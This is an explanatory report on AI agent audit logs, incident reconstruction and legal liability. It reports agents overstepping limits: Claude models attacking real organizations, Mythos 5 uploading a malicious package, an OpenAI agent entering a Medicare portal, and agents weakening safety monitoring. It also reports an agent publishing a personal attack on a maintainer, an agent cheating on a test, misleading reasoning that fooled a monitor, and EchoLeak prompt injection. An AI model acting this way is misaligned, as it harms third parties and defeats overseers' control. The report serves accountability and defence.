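A company can also register its records with an outside service. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe how such a *transparency service* works. Their design, known as SCITT, became an IETF standard in June 2026. They wrote it for statements about software, such as the results of a security scan, but Kühlewind and Birkholz want to use it for agents' audit records. For the agency's handover record, `del-2`, it would work like this:

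1. The agency signs the record, or a hash of it if the content is confidential.
2. The transparency service checks the signature and applies its registration rules, which are themselves in the log.
3. The service adds the signed record to an append-only log and returns a *receipt*, which is a signed proof that the record is there.
4. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt later without contacting the service.

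If the agency later produces a version of `del-2` that includes the 300-euro limit, it won't match the receipt. But the original may have been false, since registration proves only that the agency made the statement. The agency could also register some records and hold back others. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise relying parties not to accept statements without a receipt from a service they trust. If the airline followed this advice, the agency couldn't sell any tickets without registering its orders.

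*Remote attestation* provides evidence about the computer that made the record, such as a list of hashes of the software that was running, signed by a key inside a chip. In the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the computer produces this evidence itself, and a verifier assesses it against a policy. A relying party then uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the computer.

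| Evidence for `del-2` | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's signature | Someone with the agency's key signed this text | When they signed it, and with what software |
| A receipt | This text existed by the time of registration | Whether the text was true |
| An attestation | The agency's approved software was running | Whether the agent made a sensible decision |

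An attestation would not rule out prompt injection, which also works on approved software. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest recording when no attestation is available for an action, since its absence may matter to an auditor.

### A log on the user's own computer

When Ana runs an agent on her laptop, no outside company keeps a log for her. Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own hardware, and built a program called PunkGo to provide it. Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which checks each one against the agent's permissions and budget, adds an entry to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. It can also hold certain actions until a person responds, and it logs both the request and the response.

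Zhang measured the cost on a fast desktop computer:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time to process a read-only action | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Median time to process any other action | 1.3 milliseconds |
| Actions per second | About 400 |
| Size of an inclusion proof with 10,000 entries | 448 bytes |

A language model often takes seconds to choose an action, so Ana wouldn't notice an extra millisecond. However, Zhang started each test with an empty log, and the current version slows down as the log grows because it reloads all the stored hashes whenever it adds an entry. Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical, and an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would reach that size in 100 days. Loading only the hashes needed for each new entry should solve this.

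To test for tampering, Zhang changed the third of five entries directly in the database, and the proof for that entry correctly failed. Someone with full control of the computer could still avoid detection by rebuilding the whole tree. Zhang suggests running PunkGo in protected hardware and regularly publishing the root elsewhere, but has not implemented either.

The record is also less complete than the paper's principle requires. In one test, an agent submitted 20 actions. PunkGo allowed 15 and refused five for exceeding the agent's permissions, but it logged only the 15. Those five attempts to change protected system files might have been the most useful entries for an investigator. Zhang says logging refusals could be an optional extension.

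A larger gap is that PunkGo doesn't carry out commands itself. The agent runs a command and then reports the result. PunkGo checks the report's format but not whether it is true, and if the agent doesn't report a command, the log has no entry for it. Zhang proposes comparing the agent's reports with the operating system's record of what programs did, but matching the two is an unsolved research problem.

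### Entries that are missing or false

No proof about a log's contents can reveal an event that was never logged. Numbering the entries helps an auditor notice if someone removed one from the middle, but an event that nobody logged leaves no gap in the numbers. The auditor can find it only by comparing the log with someone else's. For example, if an airline recorded 41 orders from a travel agency's AI agent in June and the agency recorded 40, at least one of the two records is wrong.

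An intruder can remove the end of a log more easily than the middle. Like a shortened HDP record, a plain hash chain stays valid without its last entries, so someone outside the agency must know how long the log was. If the agency sends its latest root to another company every ten minutes, an intruder can remove at most the last ten minutes of entries without leaving evidence. Schneier and Kelsey say operators should set the time between such contacts according to how often they expect break-ins. A program can also log "still running" every minute, so that an unexpected gap is easy to notice.

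Preventing the deletion of logs altogether requires a storage medium that nobody can erase remotely. Schneier and Kelsey mention write-once disks and paper printouts, and note that Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, connected a printer to a networked computer for this reason.

A false entry can be harder to find than a missing one. If the agency's agent misreads Ana's limit as 3,000 euros and logs that figure, every hash, signature and receipt will still be valid. Someone can find the mistake only by comparing the entry with the message from Ana's assistant.

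### Which event came first

An investigator can usually tell the order of events in a single log from the position of the entries, but often has to rely on clocks to order events across two logs. Suppose Ana's assistant records that she withdrew her permission at 10:00:20, while the airline records the sale at 10:00:12. If the airline's clock was 15 seconds slow, the sale took place at 10:00:27, seven seconds after she withdrew permission, even though the recorded times put it first.

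Hashes can settle some of these cases. If the airline's entry for the sale contains a hash of the agency's order, the order must already have existed, whatever the clocks showed. Schneier and Kelsey extend this idea by having machines regularly record each other's latest hash in their own logs. Doing so once a minute might not settle a seven-second difference between Ana's assistant and the airline, but it would expose a clock that was an hour wrong. It would also make old entries harder to alter unnoticed, because they would no longer match the hash in the other company's log.

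A receipt shows only the latest time at which a record could have been signed. The agency could sign a record on Monday but not register it until Wednesday, after registering one it signed on Tuesday. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a transparency service's log may not list statements in the order companies issued them.

### Keeping the recorder away from the agent

An agent that can write to its own log may also be able to edit the log or switch it off. The agent might do so because an attacker controls it, or because the logging program seems to interfere with its task. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

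The recorder needs its own account and signing key, and the agent should be unable to change the recorder's settings or past entries. Kühlewind and Birkholz want records stored separately from the agent. They also want an independent auditing service to sign the records with its own key and register them with a transparency service before they leave the system where they originated.

They also allow the computer that runs an agent to record it, which is simpler, but warn that the recorder and the agent could then collude. Outside registration or an independent recorder reduces that risk.

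In another option they describe, agents send each other their records over the connection they already use. Ana's assistant and the agency would then each hold a copy of the other's records. If either company later changed its own records, they would no longer match the other company's copy. This is easy to set up, but it relies more on the companies, because each one runs both an agent and the store that holds the records.

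To preserve the chain of custody once an investigation begins, the investigator should copy the log, compute a hash of the copy, and record who collected it and when. Later readers can use the hash to check that they have the same file, but it won't reveal any changes the agency made before the investigator copied the log.

The investigator may not need to read everything. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the machine encrypts each entry with a key derived from the current secret and the type of entry:

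```
K[j] = H("Encryption Key" || W[j] || A[j])
```

`W[j]` is the entry's type, such as "purchase" or "conversation". The trusted computer can give an investigator the keys for the purchases and withhold those for Ana's conversations. These keys let the investigator read entries but not forge them.

### How long the records last

Logs are often lost before anyone asks for them. Sophos (2026), a security company, publishes an annual report on the break-ins it investigates. According to IT-Online, the 2026 report found that cases of logs missing because of retention problems had doubled in a year. Much of the increase came from firewalls, the devices that filter network traffic, which kept their logs for seven days by default and in some cases for only 24 hours.

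According to Sophos' *Stopping Real-World Attacks*, that report is based on 661 critical cases between November 2024 and October 2025. The organisations involved needed outside help after a serious attack, so their logs may be worse than average.

Attackers also delete logs. Intelligent CISO's *Sophos report reveals telemetry gaps in 42% of cyberattack cases* describes an earlier report in which logs were missing in nearly 42% of the cases studied. Attackers had disabled or wiped the logs in 82% of those, or about a third of all the cases. A copy on a separate system would probably have survived many of these attacks, but it would not help if its owner deleted it after a week.

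Seven days of logs may be enough for some break-ins, since the median time attackers spent inside a network was three days in the 2026 report. But customers like Ana may not notice a wrong charge until weeks later. Apart from any legal minimum, a company should therefore keep its records at least as long as customers can dispute a purchase.

Agents make this more expensive because their logs contain long texts. Suppose the agency's agent handles 20,000 requests a day, each with 50 kilobytes of messages and fare lists:

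| What the agency keeps | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | 1 gigabyte | 365 gigabytes |
| One 32-byte hash per request | 640 kilobytes | 234 megabytes |

If the agency kept only the hashes, it could still use one to confirm that the assistant's copy of Ana's order was genuine, but the hash would be useless if neither company had kept the text.

Crosby and Wallach describe a way to delete some entries without casting doubt on the rest. The operator labels each entry, and the tree's hashes also cover the labels. The agency could then delete searches after 30 days, keep purchases for two years, and prove to an auditor that it had removed only searches. But the proof depends on correct labels. If the agency had labelled Ana's purchase as a search, it could delete that entry and still pass the check.

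## Reconstructing an incident

An investigator with good logs still has to decide what to establish first. For an action like the purchase of Ana's ticket, the work divides into six steps:

1. Fix the harmful action. Establish what happened, where and when, from the record made where the action took effect. For Ana, that is the airline's entry for a 1,900-euro ticket, not her agent's summary.
2. Find the agent. Identify the program that acted, and check that it wasn't a person using the same account.
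3. Find its operator and its principal, who may be different people.
4. Recover the authority in force. Replay the approvals, limits and withdrawals up to the moment of the action.
5. Recover the inputs. Collect everything the agent had read, including its standing instructions and any notes it had saved earlier.
6. Test rival explanations. List the ways the action could have come about, work out what each would have left in the records, and look for it. If possible, rerun the agent with one thing changed.

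Investigators should ask companies to preserve records before starting the first step, because steps 4 and 5 depend on logs that companies delete. Any step can still end in "unknown" if the records were already deleted or never stored. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default.

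### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues borrow from fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. *System factors* are fixed features of the agent, such as its training, standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools. *Contextual factors* are circumstances of a particular use, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with a planted instruction. *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply that it has a mind like a person's.

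Each kind of cause calls for different information:

| Kind | Possible cause of Ana's ticket | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The agent's code cuts off long messages, and the limit was at the end | Logs of each component, and a list of recent changes to the software |
| Contextual | A web page told booking agents to choose business class | Ana's prompt, a copy of the page, and the replies from the agent's tools |
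| Cognitive | The agent read the limit but treated it as a preference | The model's written reasoning, its replies and its actions |

An incident can have more than one cause. If a planted instruction led an agent to make a purchase, then a web page contained the instruction, a filter missed it, and the model followed it. Each cause suggests a different repair, so an investigator who stops at the first may leave the other two in place.

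Ezell and colleagues tried the method on EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information allowed them to suggest a cause of each kind but confirm few details. For example, they couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised that they weren't and followed them anyway. To find out, they would need the logs, the model's reasoning, and documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix.

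They therefore want companies to keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, and to include at least a redacted version in incident reports. Reports should also give the exact model version and settings.

### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The agent then published a 1,100-word article attacking him personally. Shambaugh investigated the case himself and published his findings on The Shamblog in a series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

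The first two steps were fairly easy. The article was public, and it came from an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The account identified itself as an agent running on OpenClaw, a program that people can run on their own computers. But nothing public showed who ran the agent.

After Shambaugh asked for help, a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the account's public activity. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the article 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was running by itself, and given this pattern, it is very unlikely that a person typed everything by hand.

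The activity data couldn't show whether somebody had sent the agent a private message in the seventh hour, and it didn't help locate the operator. Shambaugh sorted the activity by time of day, but the agent spent much of its time answering other people, so the pattern probably reflected when American users were awake.

In a comment, the agent wrote that it had deployed itself and that its operator had told it, after the incident, to stop arguing with maintainers. Shambaugh advised against putting much weight on either statement.

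He publicly asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they wished, and share the history of `SOUL.md`, the file that defined the agent's personality. As proof, the operator could send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would show that the sender controlled the account, though only at the time of posting, without revealing their name.

### What the operator added

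The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In the statement that The Shamblog quotes, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, blog often about its work and manage its own reminders. Their messages were usually five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

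The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before publication. Between those denials, the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The sentence is probably missing a "not", but readers can't confirm that without the message log.

They had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and had switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything it did. Each company receives only the requests sent to its own models. Suppose one company's model read Shambaugh's rejection, a second company's wrote the article and a third's wrote the apology that followed. Each company's log would record only part of the incident, and none of the companies would have an obvious way to tell that the parts were connected.

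One fragment of the record might still have been enough to reconstruct the incident. Each request to a model usually includes its instructions and the recent history, so the company whose model wrote the article probably also received the personality file and the operator's latest messages. Shambaugh would have had to find out which company that was and contact it before it deleted the log.

Shambaugh weighed three explanations:

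| Explanation | His odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without direction | 75% | The long stretch of activity, the speed and style of the writing, and the lack of further attacks |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator could send messages throughout, left the agent running for six days afterwards, and gave an account nobody can verify |
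| A person wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% | No agent had done this before, and people often pose as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents |

The operator's statement had curly apostrophes and the agent's posts had straight ones, which suggests that the operator wrote the statement in a different program. This small difference supports the first explanation without relying on the operator's word, although anyone trying to deceive Shambaugh could have produced it deliberately.

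Even if the agent acted without direction, it is unclear who made it so combative. The personality file allowed the agent to edit it and included the line "Don't stand down", but the operator didn't know when that line had appeared. Another line, "Your a scientific programming God!", contains the kind of mistake a person makes, so a person and the agent may each have written part of the file.

A few records would have settled most of this:

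| Open question | Record that would settle it | Who may have had it |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone order the article? | All messages to the agent before it was published | The operator, and in part the model companies |
| Who wrote the combative lines? | Dated versions of `SOUL.md` | The operator |
| Did a model write the article? | The request and reply that produced the text | One model company |
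| Who is the operator? | Sign-up or payment details | GitHub or the model companies |

The operator published the file but not its history, and Shambaugh's only logs were of the agent's activity on GitHub. What the agent was allowed to do is clearer, if the operator's account is true. The operator hadn't asked for an attack but had given the agent standing permission to publish without review.

### When the operator is known

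Shambaugh knew about the harm at once but couldn't find the operator. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI operated the agents and held the logs, but took weeks or months to notice what had happened.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three real organizations during security tests. Anthropic had authorized each model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look.

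At step 4, an investigator would therefore find permission to attack a fictional target and no sentence excluding real ones. Only the owner of a real target could give permission to attack it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar case from a UK AI Security Institute test, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and it still took actions that nobody had authorized.

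Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Anthropic found the three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. By the time it published its account, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

The review missed a fourth incident, from January, because it had left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and has agreed to investigate independently. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, concludes that "an audit is only as credible as its coverage". Before accepting that a company found nothing else, an investigator should ask how it chose the logs it searched.

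### The Medicare portal

In OpenAI's case, the affected organization learned of the breach weeks after the company did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) accepts that the company's models accessed government websites without authorization. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of public products.

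OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of runs. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. The email went to an address for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

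| Incident | Action | Operator found it | Affected organisation told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July, for those it could reach |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | By 9 September |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

In the Medicare case, 83 days passed between the action and the email. OpenAI knew about the action for at least 29 of those days, so better detection would not have shortened that part of the delay. Any logs that Services Australia kept for only a month would have been deleted before it had a reason to check them.

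The public evidence was also thinner. In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, Martin (2026) reported in late September that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. The prime minister had said the agent got around repeated refusals. But archived copies of the website showed that the site's code pointed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent might simply have gone where the site directed it.

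In its email, which became public later, OpenAI wrote that the model had made the server carry out instructions and had created a small test file there. This goes beyond opening a page and counts against that innocent reading. OpenAI also reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but iTnews ran the headline *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal*. Outsiders would need the logs from both sides to resolve this discrepancy.

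Raftari grades evidence about such incidents and puts first-hand documents from the parties in the top class, above press reports. This is sensible for establishing what a company admits, but it works less well for disputed points, because the company that supplies the best evidence may also have the most to lose from it. The archived website was useful partly because neither side had written it for the dispute.

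Public databases omit much of this detail. The AI Incident Database entry mentions that OpenAI notified the government but not how long OpenAI took to do so. It also dates the incident to 18 June, probably because early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia was still 18 June in the United States. An investigator who relied on that date could search the wrong day of the server's logs and miss the event.

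### Finding the responsible step automatically

Once investigators have a log, they may want software to find the mistake in it. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues (2025) created a benchmark for this called Who and When, from the failed runs of 127 systems in which several agents worked together. People had marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error. The definition of that error uses a hypothetical correction:

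```
Z(run) = 1                        the run failed
Z(run with step t corrected) = 0  it would have succeeded
```

If several steps meet both conditions, only the earliest counts. Suppose the agency's agent omits Ana's limit at step 4 and the airline's agent picks business class at step 6. Correcting either step might have saved her money, but the benchmark would count only step 4. That rule is reasonable for repairing software but would be a poor way to settle a dispute, because it leaves out the airline's choice.

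The researchers tried giving a language model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly narrow the search to half the log. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. At that rate, the software would name the wrong party in nearly half of all cases like Ana's. These results come from models available in early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

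Companies already use newer models for the related task of finding incidents. After the missed January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is encouraging, but four cases are a small test, and finding them doesn't show how many unknown incidents the search would miss. Recognizing a break-in in a transcript is also easier than determining which of several agents caused it.

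### A model's reasoning as testimony

Many models write out reasoning before they act, which can be very informative for investigators trying to explain what a model did. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that wrote down its plan to cheat on a test by skipping part of it. They also warn that written reasoning doesn't always match what produced the answer, and that training a model not to write about misbehaviour can teach it to hide the misbehaviour instead. Before relying on a model's written reasoning, an investigator should therefore ask how the developer trained the model.

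Anthropic's own investigation shows how such reasoning can mislead. In July the company concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, and it considered the incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had decided that it had been too confident about the models' beliefs, since its only evidence was what the models had written.

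The change came mostly from experiments on the transcripts it already had. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Early in the run the model wrote that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, then decided that it was simulated. Anthropic tested that explanation in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
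| Compare how the model read the evidence during the run and in isolation | It clearly labelled the evidence as real in 1% of actions during the run, but separate copies judged 79% of the same outputs to be real |
| Rerun the decision to upload with stronger signs that the internet was real | The share of replies admitting it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share taking the harmful course stayed near 45% |
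| State outright that the system was on the public internet | The model never continued by the original route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated way to upload the package |
| Ask about real-world harm, and describe the answer as private | The share admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27% |

The second result is the strongest evidence against the July account. If the belief in a simulation had caused the upload, weakening the belief should have made the upload less common. The third result shows that the belief still mattered, since certainty did stop the original plan. Anthropic now attributes the incident to biased reading of the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task.

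Reruns also cast doubt on one model's better behaviour. In July, Anthropic found it encouraging that an internal research model had stopped once it identified its target as real. When the company reran that part of the transcript, the model continued the attack most of the time. The model may have stopped by chance the first time, and nobody could have learned this from reading the original run alone.

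These experiments have weaknesses too, because edited transcripts don't perfectly reproduce the original situation and other models graded many of the results. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, although it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis. The company still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That ranking seems backwards for questions about cause, at least in this case, because the written reasoning supported the account that Anthropic later withdrew and led an automated monitor to conclude that nothing harmful was happening.

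Written reasoning is stronger evidence of what information had reached a model than of why the model acted. If the agency's agent wrote "the customer's limit is 300 euros" and then sent an order without a limit, the agency could no longer claim that the limit had never arrived. An explanation in the next line, such as "the limit is probably flexible", would only suggest why the agent left the limit out. The agency could test that explanation by rerunning the order with a message stating that the limit was firm and checking whether the agent still omitted the limit.

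## What a trace settles about responsibility, and what it reveals about people

Tracing the 1,900-euro ticket to Ana does not settle who has to pay for it. A court would also ask whether the purchase binds her and whether anyone owes her compensation. Most of the rules it would apply are older than today's AI agents.

### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as an employee who orders supplies for a company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American rules, which distinguish two kinds of authority. An agent has *actual authority* if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has told it, that the principal wants the action. It has *apparent authority* if an outsider reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the agent may act.

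If Ana had sent a human assistant with a 300-euro limit, the assistant would have had actual authority to decide details she left open, such as the airline, but not to spend 1,900 euros. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that a human agent who overspends may have to pay the difference, which here would be 1,600 euros.

The agency could still argue that Ana's agent had apparent authority, because her card settings there allowed purchases up to 5,000 euros. That argument is weak if the agency received her 300-euro limit with the request. It is also weak if the agency relied only on a message from her agent such as "my customer will pay any price", since the agency's belief that the agent had authority has to come from Ana's own conduct.

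Apparent authority can also outlast a withdrawal. If Ana tells her agent to stop, the agency may still rely on the old permission as long as it reasonably believes the permission stands. An investigator therefore needs to know both when Ana withdrew the permission and when the agency learned of it.

These rules don't fit software neatly. A legal agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, and an AI assistant can't agree to anything or pay Ana 1,600 euros. A court might treat the company behind the assistant as her agent. If that company had appointed the booking agency to act for her, the company would be responsible to her for the agency's conduct too, and she could take her complaint to that company alone.

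A human agent also owes the principal a duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai describe an AI agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach that duty, but the user of an AI agent may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

### The agent as a tool

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, treats an "electronic agent" more simply, as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 US states have adopted it. Under this law, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms, so Ana could not escape the purchase merely because no human had approved the ticket.

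The agency would still have to show that the order came from her or her tool. The Act allows any kind of evidence for this, including a security procedure such as a password or a digital signature. According to its official comments, such a procedure may be needed to answer a claim that a hacker intervened.

The Act's rules on errors sometimes let a person cancel after making a mistake while dealing with a seller's program, if the program offered no chance to correct it. The buyer must also report the mistake promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. These rules could cover Ana typing 3000 instead of 300 on the agency's website, but not an error by her own agent.

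Another rule applies if the two sides agreed on a security procedure for detecting changes in transmission. Ana can cancel if her side followed the procedure, the agency skipped it, and the check would have revealed the change. Comparing an order with a signed mandate could plausibly count as such a procedure. In other cases the ordinary law of mistake applies, and the outcome can depend on whether the agency had reason to know something was wrong.

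The Act's drafters foresaw in 1999 that programs might act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They expected courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

### When the agent does something unexpected

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only in countries that enact it. Article 7 attributes an automated action according to any procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose. An unexpected result does not change the attribution.

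UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the law lists factors that help identify the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The company behind Ana's assistant may control many settings, but she used the assistant to buy herself a flight, so the purchase would probably count as hers. Attributing the purchase to her doesn't decide liability, and she keeps any claim she has against the company.

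Article 8, which countries may leave out, is more useful to her. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if both of these conditions hold:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

A ticket at more than six times her limit probably meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on what the agency received. The article also covers interference by outsiders, so it could apply to the hotel page with the hidden instruction. If the hotel planted the instruction itself, it could hardly deny knowing that Ana didn't expect a suite, but it might not have known if an anonymous guest had put the instruction in a review.

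In all three sets of rules, much depends on what the seller knew, which makes the agency's copy of the incoming request at least as important as Ana's prompt. The likely outcomes are:

| What the records show | Ana's likely position |
|---|---|
| Her own agent left out the limit | The ticket probably binds her, but she may have a claim against the company behind her assistant |
| The agency received the limit and dropped it | She has a strong case against the agency |
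| The airline's agent received the limit and ignored it | She has a strong case for a refund, and the agency and the airline may dispute who bears the loss |
| She agreed at 9:58 to pay up to 2,000 euros | The ticket probably binds her |

Consumer law or the contract may change any of these results.

### The first rulings

Courts have decided few cases about AI agents. The most important so far is Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's Comet browser, whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop. Amazon sued in November 2025 under laws against unauthorized computer access, and a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off the site. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, cancelled that order.

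The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and concluded that its users, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, explain that this conclusion depended partly on how the software worked. Comet sent information about the screen from the user's device to Perplexity, which sent instructions back, so Perplexity's servers never connected directly to Amazon's. The result might be different for an agent that runs entirely on a company's servers. A record that names only `ana-assistant` would omit where the software ran, which could decide such a case.

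The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts. They also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service against its own customers. The digital rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity's position in court, welcomed the decision partly because Amazon's theory could have exposed users to criminal liability. But users may still be sued. Sheridan and colleagues advise retailers to explicitly prohibit automated agents in their terms, and a shop that did so could accuse Ana of breaking the contract.

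### Blaming the model, and blaming the user

A principal who regrets a purchase can easily blame the model. If only Ana's side has a record of the conversation, the agency can't tell whether her agent ignored a limit or she made one up after seeing the bill. Companies have tried the same excuse. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

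A signed authorization makes the excuse easier to test. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* argues that any analysis of a contract is unstable if nobody can show who acted and whether the principal authorized the action. The signed authorization supplies some of that evidence. It also protects Ana, because the agency would find it hard to dispute a signed limit of 300 euros.

The objection is that a signature can put the blame on the person with the least control. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how the nearest human is often held responsible when an automated system fails. She called that person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

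A trace that ends with Ana tapping Approve could have this effect. She didn't choose the model, write the text on the screen or decide how often her agent would ask her. Most testers in Anthropic's approval study approved a dangerous command this way. Some providers also use their terms to disclaim responsibility for purchases from other companies, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may refuse to enforce terms that put all the responsibility on the user.

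Hu and colleagues answer that a good record can show every party's part. They make each party's share of responsibility proportional to this product:

```
causal contribution × (1 if it could have foreseen the harm, otherwise 0)
```

Suppose tests put the contributions to Ana's loss at 0.6 for the agency, 0.3 for the company behind her assistant and 0.1 for Ana herself, and only the agency and the company could have foreseen the loss. The agency would then bear two-thirds of the responsibility, the company one-third and Ana none. Hu and colleagues also allow for some remaining responsibility to fall on institutions, such as regulators, that could have closed a gap but didn't.

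Foresight is judged by what a reasonably informed party would have known, so a company can't escape responsibility by avoiding the evidence. After Anthropic's study, a company that relied on approvals alone would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a careless approval. Blycha and colleagues similarly argue that, because published incidents show agents exceeding their instructions, that kind of harm is foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted the particular action.

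This reply is convincing in principle, though the arithmetic is more exact than the evidence will usually be. It also requires more than a delegation chain, because Ana's chain doesn't include the developer who trained the model or the designer of the approval screen. To show their part, the operator would have to record the model version, the settings, the text Ana saw and the safety checks in force.

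California's pending lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may clarify what developers owe the public. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Blycha and colleagues note that the lawsuit followed several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face break-in.

### Legal duties to keep records

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. An agent that books flights would normally fall outside this category.

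| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

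Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods. The logs are meant to help companies notice risks and monitor the system, and Article 12 has no general requirement to record who authorized an action. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, because those systems' logs must identify the people who verified each match.

These duties do not apply yet. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, April 2026) gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the main high-risk rules. An amendment has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

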